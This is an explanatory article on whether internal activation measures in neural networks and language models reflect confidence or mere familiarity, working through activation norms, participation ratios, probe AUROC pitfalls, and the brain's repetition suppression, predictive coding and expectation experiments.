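# Do Activation Signals in Neural Networks Show Confidence or Only Familiarity?

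## Confidence, familiarity and how activations are measured

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of simple calculations. The intermediate numbers are its activations, and anyone who can run the network can record them. Some measurements of activations change when the input is familiar, because the activity grows, shrinks or becomes concentrated in fewer places. Similarly, the brain usually responds more weakly to a picture the second time, which neuroscientists call repetition suppression.

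Researchers are interested in these measurements largely because language models, the networks behind chatbots, often produce false answers as fluently as true ones. A measurement inside the network that tracked its certainty could flag likely errors with little extra computation. But the measurement might track only whether the subject appeared in the network's training data. Certainty and familiarity usually go together, in networks as in people, so telling them apart requires carefully defined terms and a little arithmetic.

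### The parts of a network

The smallest part of a neural network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight set during training, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input, and the activations of a whole layer, listed in order, form a vector. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer they have one vector for each token, called the hidden state. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) studies LLaMA-3-8B, a model from Meta whose hidden state has 4,096 entries.

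The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible output, such as each image class or each token that could come next. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread across the options. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign changed. It is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when every option is equally likely. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the three probabilities above is 0.83, out of a possible 1.10.

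Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps their order but raises the top probability to 0.87 and lowers the entropy to 0.44. The size of the logits can therefore affect how certain a network appears, which is one reason to suspect that larger activations accompany greater certainty.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations, such as whether the network's answer will be right. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses one of the simplest kinds. It takes the average activation vector of the attempts that passed a test, subtracts the average of those that failed, and scores each attempt by how far its vector extends along the resulting direction. A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain something useful for the prediction, but not what it is, because a probe can learn the task itself, as *Not One Belief* (2026) cautions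 in its study of how models hold on to answers in conversation. A probe for right answers may have learned little more than which topics the network tends to answer correctly.

### Size and concentration

Activation magnitude is the overall size of a layer's activity on one input. The usual measure is the length, or norm, of the activation vector. For a layer with activations a₁ to aₙ it is

norm = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²).

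Concentration is the extent to which a few units carry the activity. A common measure is the inverse participation ratio, the sum of fourth powers over the squared sum of squares:

IPR = (a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + … + aₙ⁴) / (a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)².

Physicists use this ratio to tell whether a vector has a few large entries or many small ones. *Spectra of Sparse Random Matrices* (2008) gives the two extremes, which are 1 when a single component is non-zero and about 1/N when all N components are equally large. One divided by the ratio is therefore an effective number of active units. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, interprets it this way. A "sharpened" response has become more concentrated.

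Magnitude and concentration are independent of each other, as four small vectors show.

| Activations | Norm | IPR | Effective active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3, 3, 3) | 6 | 0.25 | 4 |
| (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying every activation by the same number changes the norm but not the IPR. Weaker activity on repeated inputs is therefore not evidence of sharpening by itself, or vice versa.

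The fourth powers make the ratio very sensitive to outliers. If a hundred units have an activation of 1, adding one unit with an activation of 10 lowers the effective number of active units from 100 to about 4. Large language models contain a handful of units with enormous values that hardly depend on the input, so the Bielik study first caps activations at the 99th percentile. The study tried three other cut-offs on one model. The ratio still distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, but less well than with the cut-off used for the main results.

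Papers also use the name "participation ratio" for other quantities. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it describes how activations vary over a whole collection of inputs and has no value for any single input. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) applies the inverse participation ratio to weights, which do not change from one input to the next after training. Neither number can show how certain a network is about a particular question.

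### Familiarity, confidence and correctness

An input can be "familiar" in two ways. Training familiarity is how much the input, or inputs like it, appeared in the training data. Contextual repetition means that the input has already appeared in the same session, prompt or experiment. A string of random letters that a user pastes twice into a prompt is repeated in context, even though it never appeared in the training data. A famous line of verse that appears once in a prompt is familiar from training but not repeated in context.

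"Confidence" also has two meanings. Output confidence is the probability that the network assigns to its own answer. For a one-token answer, it comes directly from the softmax. For a longer answer, researchers have to combine the scores of many tokens, usually by averaging them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four such scores on five reasoning models, including the logarithm of the top probability and the negative entropy. All four were higher on the later pieces of a word than on its first piece, probably because the start of a word nearly determines the rest of its spelling. They were also higher on digits and punctuation than on ordinary words. Part of a high average may therefore come from the form of the text, regardless of whether the answer is true.

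Reported confidence is what a model states when someone asks how sure it is. It can be nearly useless as a measurement. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 87 to 97% of the numerical ratings from fairly small models were at the top of the scale. Even when reported confidence varies, it does not necessarily track output confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found the two partly independent in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Correctness differs from both because it depends on the facts. In the same experiment, output confidence, after being adjusted to match the model's real accuracy, was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in only about 62% of pairs.

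Researchers sometimes use one of these quantities as a proxy for another. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, estimates how familiar statements are to a model from its next-token probabilities. This may be reasonable when the training data are unavailable, but a familiarity measure built from output probabilities cannot show whether familiarity and confidence ever diverge.

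### Where familiarity and confidence part

To find out what a signal tracks, it helps to look at inputs on which the candidates disagree.

Some things are familiar but uncertain. Coins are familiar, but nobody can tell which way a tossed coin will land. Seo and colleagues quote the question "What is a happy life?" from a test of whether models recognise unanswerable questions. It uses only everyday words but has no settled answer. A familiarity signal should be high on such inputs, and a confidence signal should be low.

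Other things are unfamiliar but certain. Few people have seen the product 23 × 27, yet anyone who works it out carefully gets 621 and can be sure of it. In this case, a signal that tracks confidence should be high and one that tracks familiarity should be low.

People can also be confidently wrong about something familiar. Someone who has heard of Sydney all their life may name it without hesitation as the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. Language models likewise make confident mistakes about famous names. Such cases separate familiarity and confidence from correctness. Unlike the coin and multiplication examples, they cannot separate familiarity from confidence, because both are high. A signal that stays high here does not detect errors, though it may still track familiarity or confidence.

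People can mistake familiarity for knowledge, and psychologists have induced this mistake in experiments. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, trained people on arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, some of them repeated many times. For each problem, participants had less than 850 milliseconds to judge whether they could recall the answer or would have to compute it. Their feeling of knowing depended on their exposure to the terms of the problem and little on the answer itself. The American Federation of Teachers column *Why Students Think They Understand—When They Don't* describes a related experiment by Reder, in which people first did a task containing words such as "golf" and "par". They then tended to claim that they knew the term for one under par, whether or not they could produce it. *Metamemory in a Familiar Place* reviews this line of work and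 reports that making a cue familiar raises the feeling of knowing but generally does not improve later recognition of the answer. Repeating a question's terms can therefore raise people's confidence without adding to their knowledge. Whether anything comparable happens in a neural network has to be measured.

### A hundred questions

Most studies grade a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Because only the order of the scores matters, a network that assigned 0.99 to all its right answers and 0.98 to all its wrong ones would have an AUROC of 1.0.

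Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gets 72 of the 80 questions about familiar subjects right, and 2 of the 20 about unfamiliar subjects. Pairing each of the 74 right answers with each of the 26 wrong ones gives 74 × 26 = 1,924 pairs. Suppose also that a signal is 1 for familiar subjects and 0 for unfamiliar ones, and contains no other information.

The signal ranks a pair correctly when the right answer is on a familiar subject and the wrong one is on an unfamiliar subject, which happens in 72 × 18 = 1,296 pairs. It ranks the pair backwards in the opposite case, which happens in 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. In the remaining 612 pairs, both answers come from the same group, so the signal ties and earns half credit, worth 306. The AUROC is (1,296 + 306) / 1,924, or about 0.83, which many papers would report as a success. But within each group every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5, and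 the signal can't show which 8 familiar questions were answered wrong.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general rule as a weighted average:

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within groups) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between groups),

where λ is the fraction of pairs whose two members share a group. In the example λ is 0.32 and the between-group AUROC is 0.99, which brings the total back to 0.83. Bulut's own groups are single problems, and many experiments record only one attempt at each. There λ is zero, and the overall score contains no within-problem comparison at all.

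A more useful signal can even have a lower overall AUROC. Suppose a signal ignores familiarity and ranks a right answer above a wrong one in three out of four pairs, whichever groups the answers come from. Its overall AUROC is 0.75, below the familiarity signal's 0.83, although only this signal could help with the 8 errors. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled scores as its headline figure for this reason. It compares the effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group weakens or reverses when the groups are combined.

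Real data give results much like those from the invented hundred. Seo and colleagues gave a small text encoder only the questions from ParaRel, a factual question set, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier reached 0.83 without access to LLaMA's activations, but fell to 0.58 when the training and test questions came from different subject areas. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that uses the first few tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether the model will solve a maths problem. Its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a score based only on task difficulty reached 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

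None of this proves that a signal with a high overall AUROC reflects only familiarity. Zhou and colleagues found that output confidence, too, was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at picking the right answers among several attempts at one question, for every model and score they tried. A model can be rightly confident on easy questions, and an easy question need not be familiar, so a high overall AUROC could reflect either confidence or familiarity.

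A good score within the familiar group could also reflect differences in exposure. A network may have been trained on a million pages about one familiar subject and fifty about another, and it will probably do better on the first. A signal that rose with exposure would then score above 0.5 among familiar questions. Seo and colleagues had a similar problem with a second dataset, Mintaka. After they had removed yes-or-no questions and kept its subject areas apart, the question-only predictor still scored 0.62, and they could not identify what it was using.

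Comparing several answers to the same question is the tightest way to hold familiarity fixed, and it suits signals that researchers read while the network writes its answer. A signal measured at the end of the question, before the answer begins, is the same on every attempt, so its within-question AUROC is 0.5 no matter what it reflects. To test such a signal, researchers need different questions that are as equally familiar as possible, some of which the network answers well and others badly.

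## Theories of why repeated stimuli evoke smaller brain responses

People identify a picture faster and more accurately when they have seen it before, an effect psychologists call repetition priming. Yet much of the brain responds more weakly to the repeated picture. Gotts, Chow and Martin (2012), in *Repetition priming and repetition suppression*, find this puzzling because in tasks such as paying attention or judging motion, better performance usually goes with stronger activity in the neurons that prefer the stimulus. Since the weaker response accompanies better performance, it might be a sign of certainty, but that depends on why the response shrinks.

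### Fatigue, sharpening and facilitation

Grill-Spector, Henson and Martin (2006), in *Repetition and the brain*, compared three models. In the fatigue model, every neuron that responded to the stimulus responds less to the repeat, in proportion to its first response. In the sharpening model, mainly the neurons poorly suited to the stimulus respond less, while the best-suited ones keep firing. In the facilitation model, neurons process the repeat faster, so their activity starts earlier or ends sooner. According to *Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area*, fatigue could come from synapses that weaken with use, sharpening from inhibition between neighbouring neurons, and facilitation from synapses that strengthen.

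Suppose ten neurons each fire at a rate of 10 when a picture first appears. When the picture is repeated, fatigue might lower all ten to 7. Sharpening might leave two at 10 and lower the other eight to 6.25, which also averages 7. Facilitation might leave all ten at 10 but end the activity after 70% of the usual time, so the average over the usual time is again 7.

| | Average firing rates | Total | Norm | Effective active neurons |
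|---|---|---|---|---|
| First presentation | ten at 10 | 100 | 31.6 | 10 |
| Fatigue | ten at 7 | 70 | 22.1 | 10 |
| Sharpening | two at 10, eight at 6.25 | 70 | 22.6 | 8.2 |
| Facilitation | ten at 7 | 70 | 22.1 | 10 |

Many human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks slow changes in blood oxygen and pools the activity of millions of neurons. Because fMRI measures something close to total activity, a fall from 100 to 70 cannot show which model is right. The norm of the activity hardly helps either. The effective number of active neurons distinguishes sharpening from facilitation and fatigue, but separating those two requires a recording fast enough to show when the activity ends.

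If fatigue is the cause, a smaller response shows only that the neurons were recently active. Makukhin and Bolland, who modelled priming, repeat an objection by Grill-Spector and colleagues that fatigue does not explain why people respond faster and more accurately to repeats. Sharpening fits certainty better. If the two neurons that stay at 10 are tuned to dogs and the other eight to other animals, the pattern now favours "dog", whereas at first it favoured no animal. The pattern would then indicate certainty, and the fall in total activity would be a side effect.

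Recordings from single neurons in monkeys provide mixed support for sharpening. Gotts and colleagues report that when stimuli repeat within one session, neurons usually reduce their firing in proportion to their initial response, so the neurons that respond most strongly lose the most. The evidence for sharpening comes mainly from monkeys that trained on the same stimuli for months. Repetition within a session and familiarity from long training may therefore change neural activity in different ways. Alink, Abdulrahman and Henson (2018), in *Forward models demonstrate that repetition suppression is best modelled by local neural scaling*, simulated how proportional scaling, sharpening and two kinds of shift in tuning would appear in fMRI data. Scaling that was strongest in the neurons tuned to the repeated stimulus best matched the data from two experiments.

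Proportional scaling resembles fatigue, but fatigue does not easily explain repetition suppression over long delays. The short-term changes in cells and synapses that could cause fatigue wear off within tens of seconds, but some repetition suppression lasts much longer, and priming can last for years. Gotts and colleagues considered simple facilitation ruled out because neurons in monkeys and surgical patients do not start firing earlier when a stimulus is repeated. In a reply to commentators, however, they acknowledged further evidence for both facilitation and sharpening.

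They favoured a fourth explanation, in which neurons fire less often but more in sync with each other. Inputs that arrive together are more likely to make the next neuron fire, so fewer are needed. In one honeybee experiment they cite, a drug disrupted the synchrony of odour-responsive neurons without changing their firing rates, and the bees got worse at telling odours apart. Processing can therefore get worse, and presumably better, without a change in the amount of activity.

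### Predictive coding

Auksztulewicz and Friston (2016), in *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding*, attribute suppression to prediction, whereas the explanations so far concern the neurons that respond to a stimulus. On this theory, the brain uses a model of the causes of its sensations, such as a barking dog, to predict sensory signals. Brain areas form a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below. The lower level subtracts the prediction from its activity and sends the difference, the prediction error, up to the higher level.

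In simplified notation, let μ₁ be the estimate at one level, μ₂ the estimate at the level above, and g the function that turns μ₂ into a prediction of μ₁. At the lowest level, the sensory input takes the place of μ₁. Then

ε = μ₁ − g(μ₂)

ξ = Π × ε,

where ε is the prediction error, Π is its precision and ξ is the precision-weighted error. The theory has two kinds of unit: state units, which represent the estimates, and error units, which represent the weighted errors. Precision is the inverse of variance, so an error signal with a variance of 4 has a precision of 0.25. The weighting keeps noise from having too much influence. On a noisy street, a large mismatch between the expected and the actual sound should change a listener's estimate only a little.

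Weighted errors then change the estimates. An error from the level below pushes an estimate towards a value that better explains the input, while the error at its own level pulls it towards what the level above predicts. The estimate settles where the two balance. For example, if the level above predicts a loudness of 8 with a precision of 1, and the ear registers 10 with a precision of 3, the estimate settles at 9.5. There, the weighted error is 1.5 both for the prediction (1 × 1.5) and for the input (3 × 0.5). If the precisions were swapped, the estimate would settle at 8.5.

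This adjustment takes a fraction of a second. Learning is slower, and changes the connections so that the next prediction starts closer to the input. If the input is 10 and the prediction is 6, the error is 4. If learning removes half of the error after each presentation, the next three errors are 2, 1 and 0.5. As long as precision stays the same, the activity of the error units falls in the same proportion, which is how predictive coding explains repetition suppression.

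Auksztulewicz and Friston describe a simulation of this process in an artificial songbird. When a repeated chirp changed, errors at the lowest level peaked about 100 milliseconds after the new chirp began, and errors at the next level peaked after 150 to 250 milliseconds. The timing of both peaks matches known components of the human brain's response to sound. The extra response to the change was largest when the new chirp was first played, and its later component disappeared after about two repetitions.

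### Precision, error and confidence

Predictive coding represents confidence as precision. Friston equates the two in a commentary published with the review by Gotts and colleagues. He suggests that the brain sets precision through the gain of the error units, meaning how strongly they respond to an error of a given size.

An error unit's response is the error multiplied by its precision, so the size of the response alone does not reveal either one. An error of 2 with a precision of 1 gives a response of 2, and so does an error of 0.5 with a precision of 4. The brain gives the second error four times as much weight, but the recorded activity is the same. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter would have to change the error by a known amount. Adding 1 to each error would raise the first response to 3 and the second to 6.

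Greater confidence can produce a larger response. In the theory, the brain learns precision (Π) by minimising Π × ε² − ln Π, summed over presentations, where ε is the prediction error. This sum is smallest when precision equals one divided by the average squared error. If the typical error falls from 2 to 0.5, the best precision rises from 0.25 to 4, and the precision-weighted error (Π × ε) rises from 0.5 to 2. Better predictions shrink the response only if precision grows more slowly than this. Auksztulewicz and Friston expect the response to shrink in most cases, but suggest that growing precision may explain repetition enhancement, in which the response to a repeat is larger.

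Their review contains evidence of both processes. Garrido and colleagues (2009) played repeated tones to people and fitted a model of brain connections to their EEG (electrical activity recorded at the scalp). Connections that carry errors upwards weakened steadily with each repeat. The gain within each area, which represents precision in the theory, fell after a new tone and then recovered. In another study, the drug galantamine weakened repetition suppression. Galantamine increases the neurotransmitter acetylcholine, which raises precision according to the theory. If the theory is right about the drug, higher confidence went with less suppression.

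In an fMRI experiment that Auksztulewicz and Friston also review, volunteers repeatedly saw new scenes at low contrast for 50 milliseconds. Responses grew over roughly the first five presentations and then shrank. A response of the same size can therefore occur early or late in learning, so its size does not even show how familiar the scene is.

Precision also differs from confidence in a conclusion. In the loudness example, if the noise follows a normal distribution, the precision of the final estimate is the sum of the two precisions, 3 + 1 = 4. It would still be 4 if the ear registered 20 and the error were much larger. A conclusion can also be wrong when the error is small and precise. A good recording of a bark matches the sound a listener expects from a dog, so the error is small and reliable even though no dog is present.

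To test these ideas, researchers have to distinguish error units from state units. Auksztulewicz and Friston place error units in the superficial layers of the cortex and state units, which send predictions, in the deep layers, although they call their detailed mapping speculative. An ordinary fMRI signal combines activity from both types of unit. In another commentary on the review by Gotts and colleagues, Ewbank and Henson point out that it is uncertain how much each cell type contributes to that signal. They expect EEG to be more useful because the superficial cells probably dominate it.

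An fMRI study by de Gardelle and colleagues (2013) found that, in a brain region that responds to faces, some small patches responded less to repeated faces and others responded more. They attributed the increased responses to units that carry predictions. Auksztulewicz and Friston suggest that these responses could instead be prediction errors amplified by higher precision. Predictive coding can accommodate both smaller and larger responses, so response size alone is a weak test of it.

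### Models of familiarity memory

A network can also detect familiar inputs without predicting anything. If it learns by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, familiar inputs evoke more activity than new ones. An anti-Hebbian rule weakens those connections, so familiar inputs evoke less.

An output unit that adds up four inputs, each with a weight of 1, produces an output of 2 for the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0). If presenting the pattern changes the weight of each active input by a tenth of the output, a Hebbian rule raises those weights to 1.2, and the repeat produces 2.4. An anti-Hebbian rule lowers them to 0.8, and the repeat produces 1.6. A new pattern, (0, 0, 1, 1), still produces 2 under either rule. Both rules separate old from new equally well, in opposite directions, although neither network produces an answer to which confidence could apply.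 The pattern (1, 0, 1, 0), also new, produces 2.2 under the Hebbian rule and 1.8 under the anti-Hebbian rule because it shares one active input with the familiar pattern.

Hebbian learning can also reduce activity if it strengthens inhibitory connections. Spigler and Wilson (2017), in *Familiarization*, simulated a patch of cortex in which neurons inhibit one another. Repetition suppression appeared even when learning could change only the connections within the patch. The simulation also reproduced an experimental finding that new stimuli with similar features can disrupt the suppression when shown between repetitions.

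Familiarity need not change the amount of activity at all. Cortes, Greve and colleagues (2007), in *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*, analysed a network of N units, each with an activity of +1 or −1. A Hebbian rule stores M patterns in the connections. The familiarity signal is the network's energy,

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the activities of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. The energy is low when units with positive connections are in the same state and units with negative connections are in opposite states. It averages about −(N + M) for stored patterns and −M for new ones, with a standard deviation of √(2M). For 1,000 units and 50 stored patterns, the averages are −1,050 and −50, and the standard deviation is only 10.

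Every pattern in this network has a norm of √N and an inverse participation ratio of 1/N, so neither the magnitude nor the concentration of activation can separate old patterns from new ones. The energy separates them almost perfectly at first, but in simulations the difference faded after the units had updated about five times, as the activity settled into a stable state.

The same network can recognise patterns it cannot recall. Recall means restoring a whole pattern from an incomplete or noisy version. The number of patterns the network can recall is proportional to N, the number of units, but the number it can recognise is about N²/2, or 500,000 for 1,000 units. At that limit, the average energies of old and new patterns are still one standard deviation apart. If the 1,000-unit network stores 50,000 patterns, the averages are about three standard deviations apart, although that is far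 too many patterns for it to recall. Its familiarity signal would therefore be strong for a pattern it could not complete. Similarly, people in Reder and Ritter's experiment could feel that they knew an answer because they recognised the terms of the problem.

In the brain, familiarity often lowers activity. Cortes and colleagues cite recordings in which about 30% of neurons in the perirhinal cortex, an area involved in recognition, responded more strongly to new stimuli than to familiar ones. Either an anti-Hebbian learning rule or Hebbian learning in inhibitory connections would produce this pattern. Fatigue could also produce it over short delays.

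### Unexpected repeats

The theories make different predictions when a stimulus is repeated but unexpected. Suppose a volunteer sees pairs of faces, and the second face nearly always differs from the first. When the same face appears twice, the second appearance is both repeated and unexpected. If attention and other conditions stay the same, the simplest version of each theory predicts the following.

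| Theory | Unexpected repeat | Expected new face |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | As weak as an expected repeat | Full response |
| Sharpening | As concentrated as an expected repeat | No sharpening |
| Facilitation | As brief as an expected repeat | Usual duration |
| Predictive coding | Stronger than an expected repeat | Weaker than an unexpected new face |
| Familiarity memory | Same signal as an expected repeat | Same signal as any new face |

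A surprising repeat may increase the response simply because it attracts attention, so experiments have to vary expectation and attention separately.

Predictive coding also allows results to differ between levels of the brain. An early visual area may automatically predict that the next image will resemble the last one, even when the volunteer knows that a change is more likely. An unexpected repeat would then produce a small error there and a larger one at a higher level, where the brain represents the pattern of the whole sequence. Ewbank and Henson argue on similar grounds that failing to find an effect of conscious expectation should not count against predictive coding, because its predictions need not be conscious. A clear effect of expectation, however, would show that fatigue, sharpening or simple facilitation cannot fully explain the smaller responses to repeated stimuli.

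## Brain experiments that separate repetition from expectation

A listener who hears the same tone several times in a row comes to expect it, so a weaker response to that tone could be due to either repetition or expectation. Todorovic and de Lange (2012), in *Repetition Suppression and Expectation Suppression Are Dissociable in Time*, point out that experiments often confound the two, because the tone that breaks the series is both new and rare. Researchers have to vary repetition and expectation separately to tell their effects apart.

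### Common and rare repeats

In *Neural repetition suppression reflects fulfilled perceptual expectations* (Summerfield, Monti and colleagues, 2008), volunteers in an fMRI scanner saw pairs of faces. The second face was either the same as the first or different, and repeats made up 75% of the pairs in some blocks of trials and 25% in others. The fusiform face area, a part of the visual system that responds strongly to faces, showed more repetition suppression when repeats were common.

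Suppose repetition lowers the response by R, expectation lowers it by E, and the two reductions add up. Where repeats are common, both reductions apply to the repeated face and neither applies to the different face, so the response to the repeated face is lower by R + E. Where repeats are rare, repetition lowers the response to the repeated face and expectation lowers the response to the different face, so the difference is R − E. If expectation alone caused suppression, R would be zero, and a rare repeat would evoke a larger response than a different face. Instead, rare repeats in the 2008 experiment still lowered the response by about 28%, according to *Repetition Probability Does Not Affect fMRI Repetition Suppression for Objects* (Kovács, Kaiser and colleagues, 2013).

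Later experiments found the same effect of repeat frequency. *Overlapping multivoxel patterns for two levels of visual expectation* reports it again for faces. In *Prior expectation mediates neural adaptation to repeated sounds*, listeners' auditory cortex responded less to repeated tones, and the reduction was larger when repeats were likely. That study used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields of brain activity millisecond by millisecond. The review *Repetition suppression* lists further replications with simple shapes, voices and touch.

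In the fMRI experiments, however, even a "rare" repeat may have been the most predictable picture, because the different faces were new on every trial. A volunteer who expected a change still could not know which face would come. Suppose 25% of pairs are repeats and the other 75% draw equally on 300 faces. Each of those faces then has a 0.25% chance of appearing, while the face just shown has a 25% chance.

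*Unsuppressible Repetition Suppression and exemplar-specific Expectation Suppression in the Fusiform Face Area* makes this objection and describes an experiment that avoids it. In its main condition, 28 people saw faces that were each usually followed by one particular other face, so changes were predictable and repeats were unlikely. The fusiform face area responded less to a face that followed its usual partner, which is expectation suppression for an individual face. It also responded less to repeats, although they were unexpected and came an average of 6.5 seconds after the first face. The volunteers' learned expectations therefore cannot explain all of the suppression in this region.

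### Objects and monkeys

Kaliukhovich and Vogels (2011) used Summerfield and colleagues' design with macaque monkeys, which saw natural images and fractal patterns. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system whose neurons respond to objects and faces. They measured the firing of neurons and the local field potential, a slower voltage signal from many nearby cells. Repeats evoked weaker responses, but how often they occurred did not affect the suppression in either signal.

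Kovács and colleagues considered four possible reasons for the conflict: the species, the pictures, the type of recording and the task. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen, while the human volunteers had to watch for a target. To test whether the pictures mattered, the researchers showed eleven students the natural images that the monkeys had seen, leaving out those with faces or bodies. The students pressed a button when the two pictures in a pair differed greatly in size.

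The lateral occipital cortex is an object-sensitive region that may correspond to the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. There, repeats lowered the response by 22% when they were common and by 31% when they were rare, which would make E slightly negative in the sum above. But the standard errors were about 15 and 10 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of expectation.

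A second experiment compared responses to chairs and faces in the same ten students. In the fusiform face area, the effect of repeat frequency differed between the two categories (p = 0.004). None of the students in either experiment had noticed that repeats were more common in some blocks. They were probably unaware of the expectation that changed their responses to faces and could not have reported it as confidence.

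Yet other researchers have found that expectation affects repetition suppression to objects. Mayrhauser, Bergmann and colleagues (2014), in *Neural repetition suppression*, showed people object pictures in blocks with 75% or 25% repeats and found evidence of expectation effects in object-selective regions. Utzerath, St. John-Saaltink and colleagues (2017), in *Repetition suppression to objects is modulated by stimulus-specific expectations*, led people to expect particular objects rather than repetition in general, and these expectations also influenced suppression in the lateral occipital cortex.

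Vinken, Op de Beeck and Vogels (2018), in *Face Repetition Probability Does Not Affect Repetition Suppression in Macaque Inferotemporal Cortex*, changed both the pictures and the task. Two monkeys saw pairs of faces and had to report whether the faces were the same. The monkeys learned the odds of a repeat, and leaned towards "same" when repeats were common and towards "different" when they were rare. Both animals showed repetition suppression, but its size did not depend on the odds. *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, a 2024 review, reports that one monkey's neurons fired 21% less on repeat trials, whether repeats were common or rare.

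This experiment comes close to testing whether suppression reflects what an animal believes. The monkeys' expectations were strong enough to bias their decisions but had no detectable effect on the size of the response. The 2024 review objects that one of the recording sites, a face patch known as ML, distinguishes viewing angles much better than individual faces, and that all the faces in the experiment looked straight ahead. Neurons there may therefore not have detected that a face was different from the expected one.

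The objection is reasonable but probably incomplete. The neurons responded less when the second face matched the first, so they or their inputs must have distinguished the faces to some extent. The review recommends recording from a higher patch, such as AM, which would be a fairer test.

### Attention

Attention may explain part of the disagreement. Larsson and Smith (2011) compared people who attended to the stimuli with people whose attention was elsewhere in *fMRI Repetition Suppression*. When people attended to the stimuli, expectation influenced repetition suppression throughout the visual cortex. When their attention was diverted, the effect of expectation disappeared, but strong repetition suppression remained. Larsson and Smith conclude that suppression in fMRI combines neuronal adaptation, as in the fatigue model, with an expectation effect that requires attention.

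Other evidence also suggests that expectation effects depend more on attention than repetition effects do. In *Statistical learning attenuates visual activity only for attended stimuli*, predicted images evoked weaker responses, but not when people had to do a second task at the centre of the screen. By contrast, *Adaptation of the inferior temporal neurons and efficient visual processing* reviews recordings in which monkeys' neurons showed as much repetition suppression during a demanding task as during passive viewing.

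Attention may not always be necessary for expectation suppression. *Expectation Suppression in Early Visual Cortex Depends on Task Set* (St. John-Saaltink, Utzerath and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier experiments in which the suppression occurred during passive viewing, and even when the stimuli were irrelevant to the task. In the paper's own results, however, the suppression depended on the task.

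Inattention could therefore explain why the first monkey study found no effect of expectation. The second study also found none, but its monkeys had to compare the faces, so they had to pay attention. Inattention also makes the human results harder to interpret, because a person who shows less suppression than before may have expected the repeat less or may just have paid less attention.

### Early and late effects

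Repetition and expectation also affect the brain's response at different times. Todorovic and de Lange measured both effects with MEG while people listened to tones. According to Auksztulewicz and Friston's summary of the results, repetition suppression was strongest 40 to 60 milliseconds after a tone began, while expectation suppression appeared between 100 and 200 milliseconds. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, the effect of repetition depended on expectation.

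In vision, repetition takes effect a little later. *Prediction error and repetition suppression have distinct effects on neural representations* describes an EEG experiment with gratings (patterns of parallel stripes). Repeated gratings evoked weaker responses from 79 to 230 milliseconds and from 250 to 540 milliseconds. Feuerriegel, Churches and colleagues (2018) used EEG with pairs of faces and also found distinct effects of repetition and expectation.

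*Discrete Repetition Effects for Visual Words Compared to Faces and Animals* (2025) cites an experiment with written words in which expectation influenced repetition suppression only after 300 milliseconds. fMRI is too slow to separate such stages. If repetition alone shapes the early response and expectation changes only the late one, fMRI could show a single response that seems to depend on both.

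The 2025 study also tested whether experience with a category changes the effect of expectation. Researchers recorded EEG while Cantonese speakers saw pairs of Asian faces, Chinese words or animal pictures. A feature of the first item, such as the sex of the face, indicated how likely the second item was to be a repeat. According to the study's preprint, *Discrete repetition effects for visual words compared to faces*, predictive coding implies that the odds of a repeat should influence suppression more in categories people know well. Repetition affected the EEG differently for words than for faces and animals, but expectation did not change these effects.

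Auksztulewicz and Friston suggest that the early effect comes from low-level predictions and the later one from higher-level predictions, which would make the separate timings consistent with predictive coding. This is plausible, but it makes the early effect hard to distinguish from adaptation.

### Weaker responses that carry more information

A weaker response can contain more information about the stimulus. In *Less Is More*, Kok, Jehee and de Lange (2012) played volunteers a tone that signaled which way a grating would probably tilt. In fMRI, the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, responded less when the grating tilted as expected. But on those trials, a classifier identified the tilt more accurately from the pattern of activity across this area. The researchers concluded that expectation sharpened the cortex's representation of the grating.

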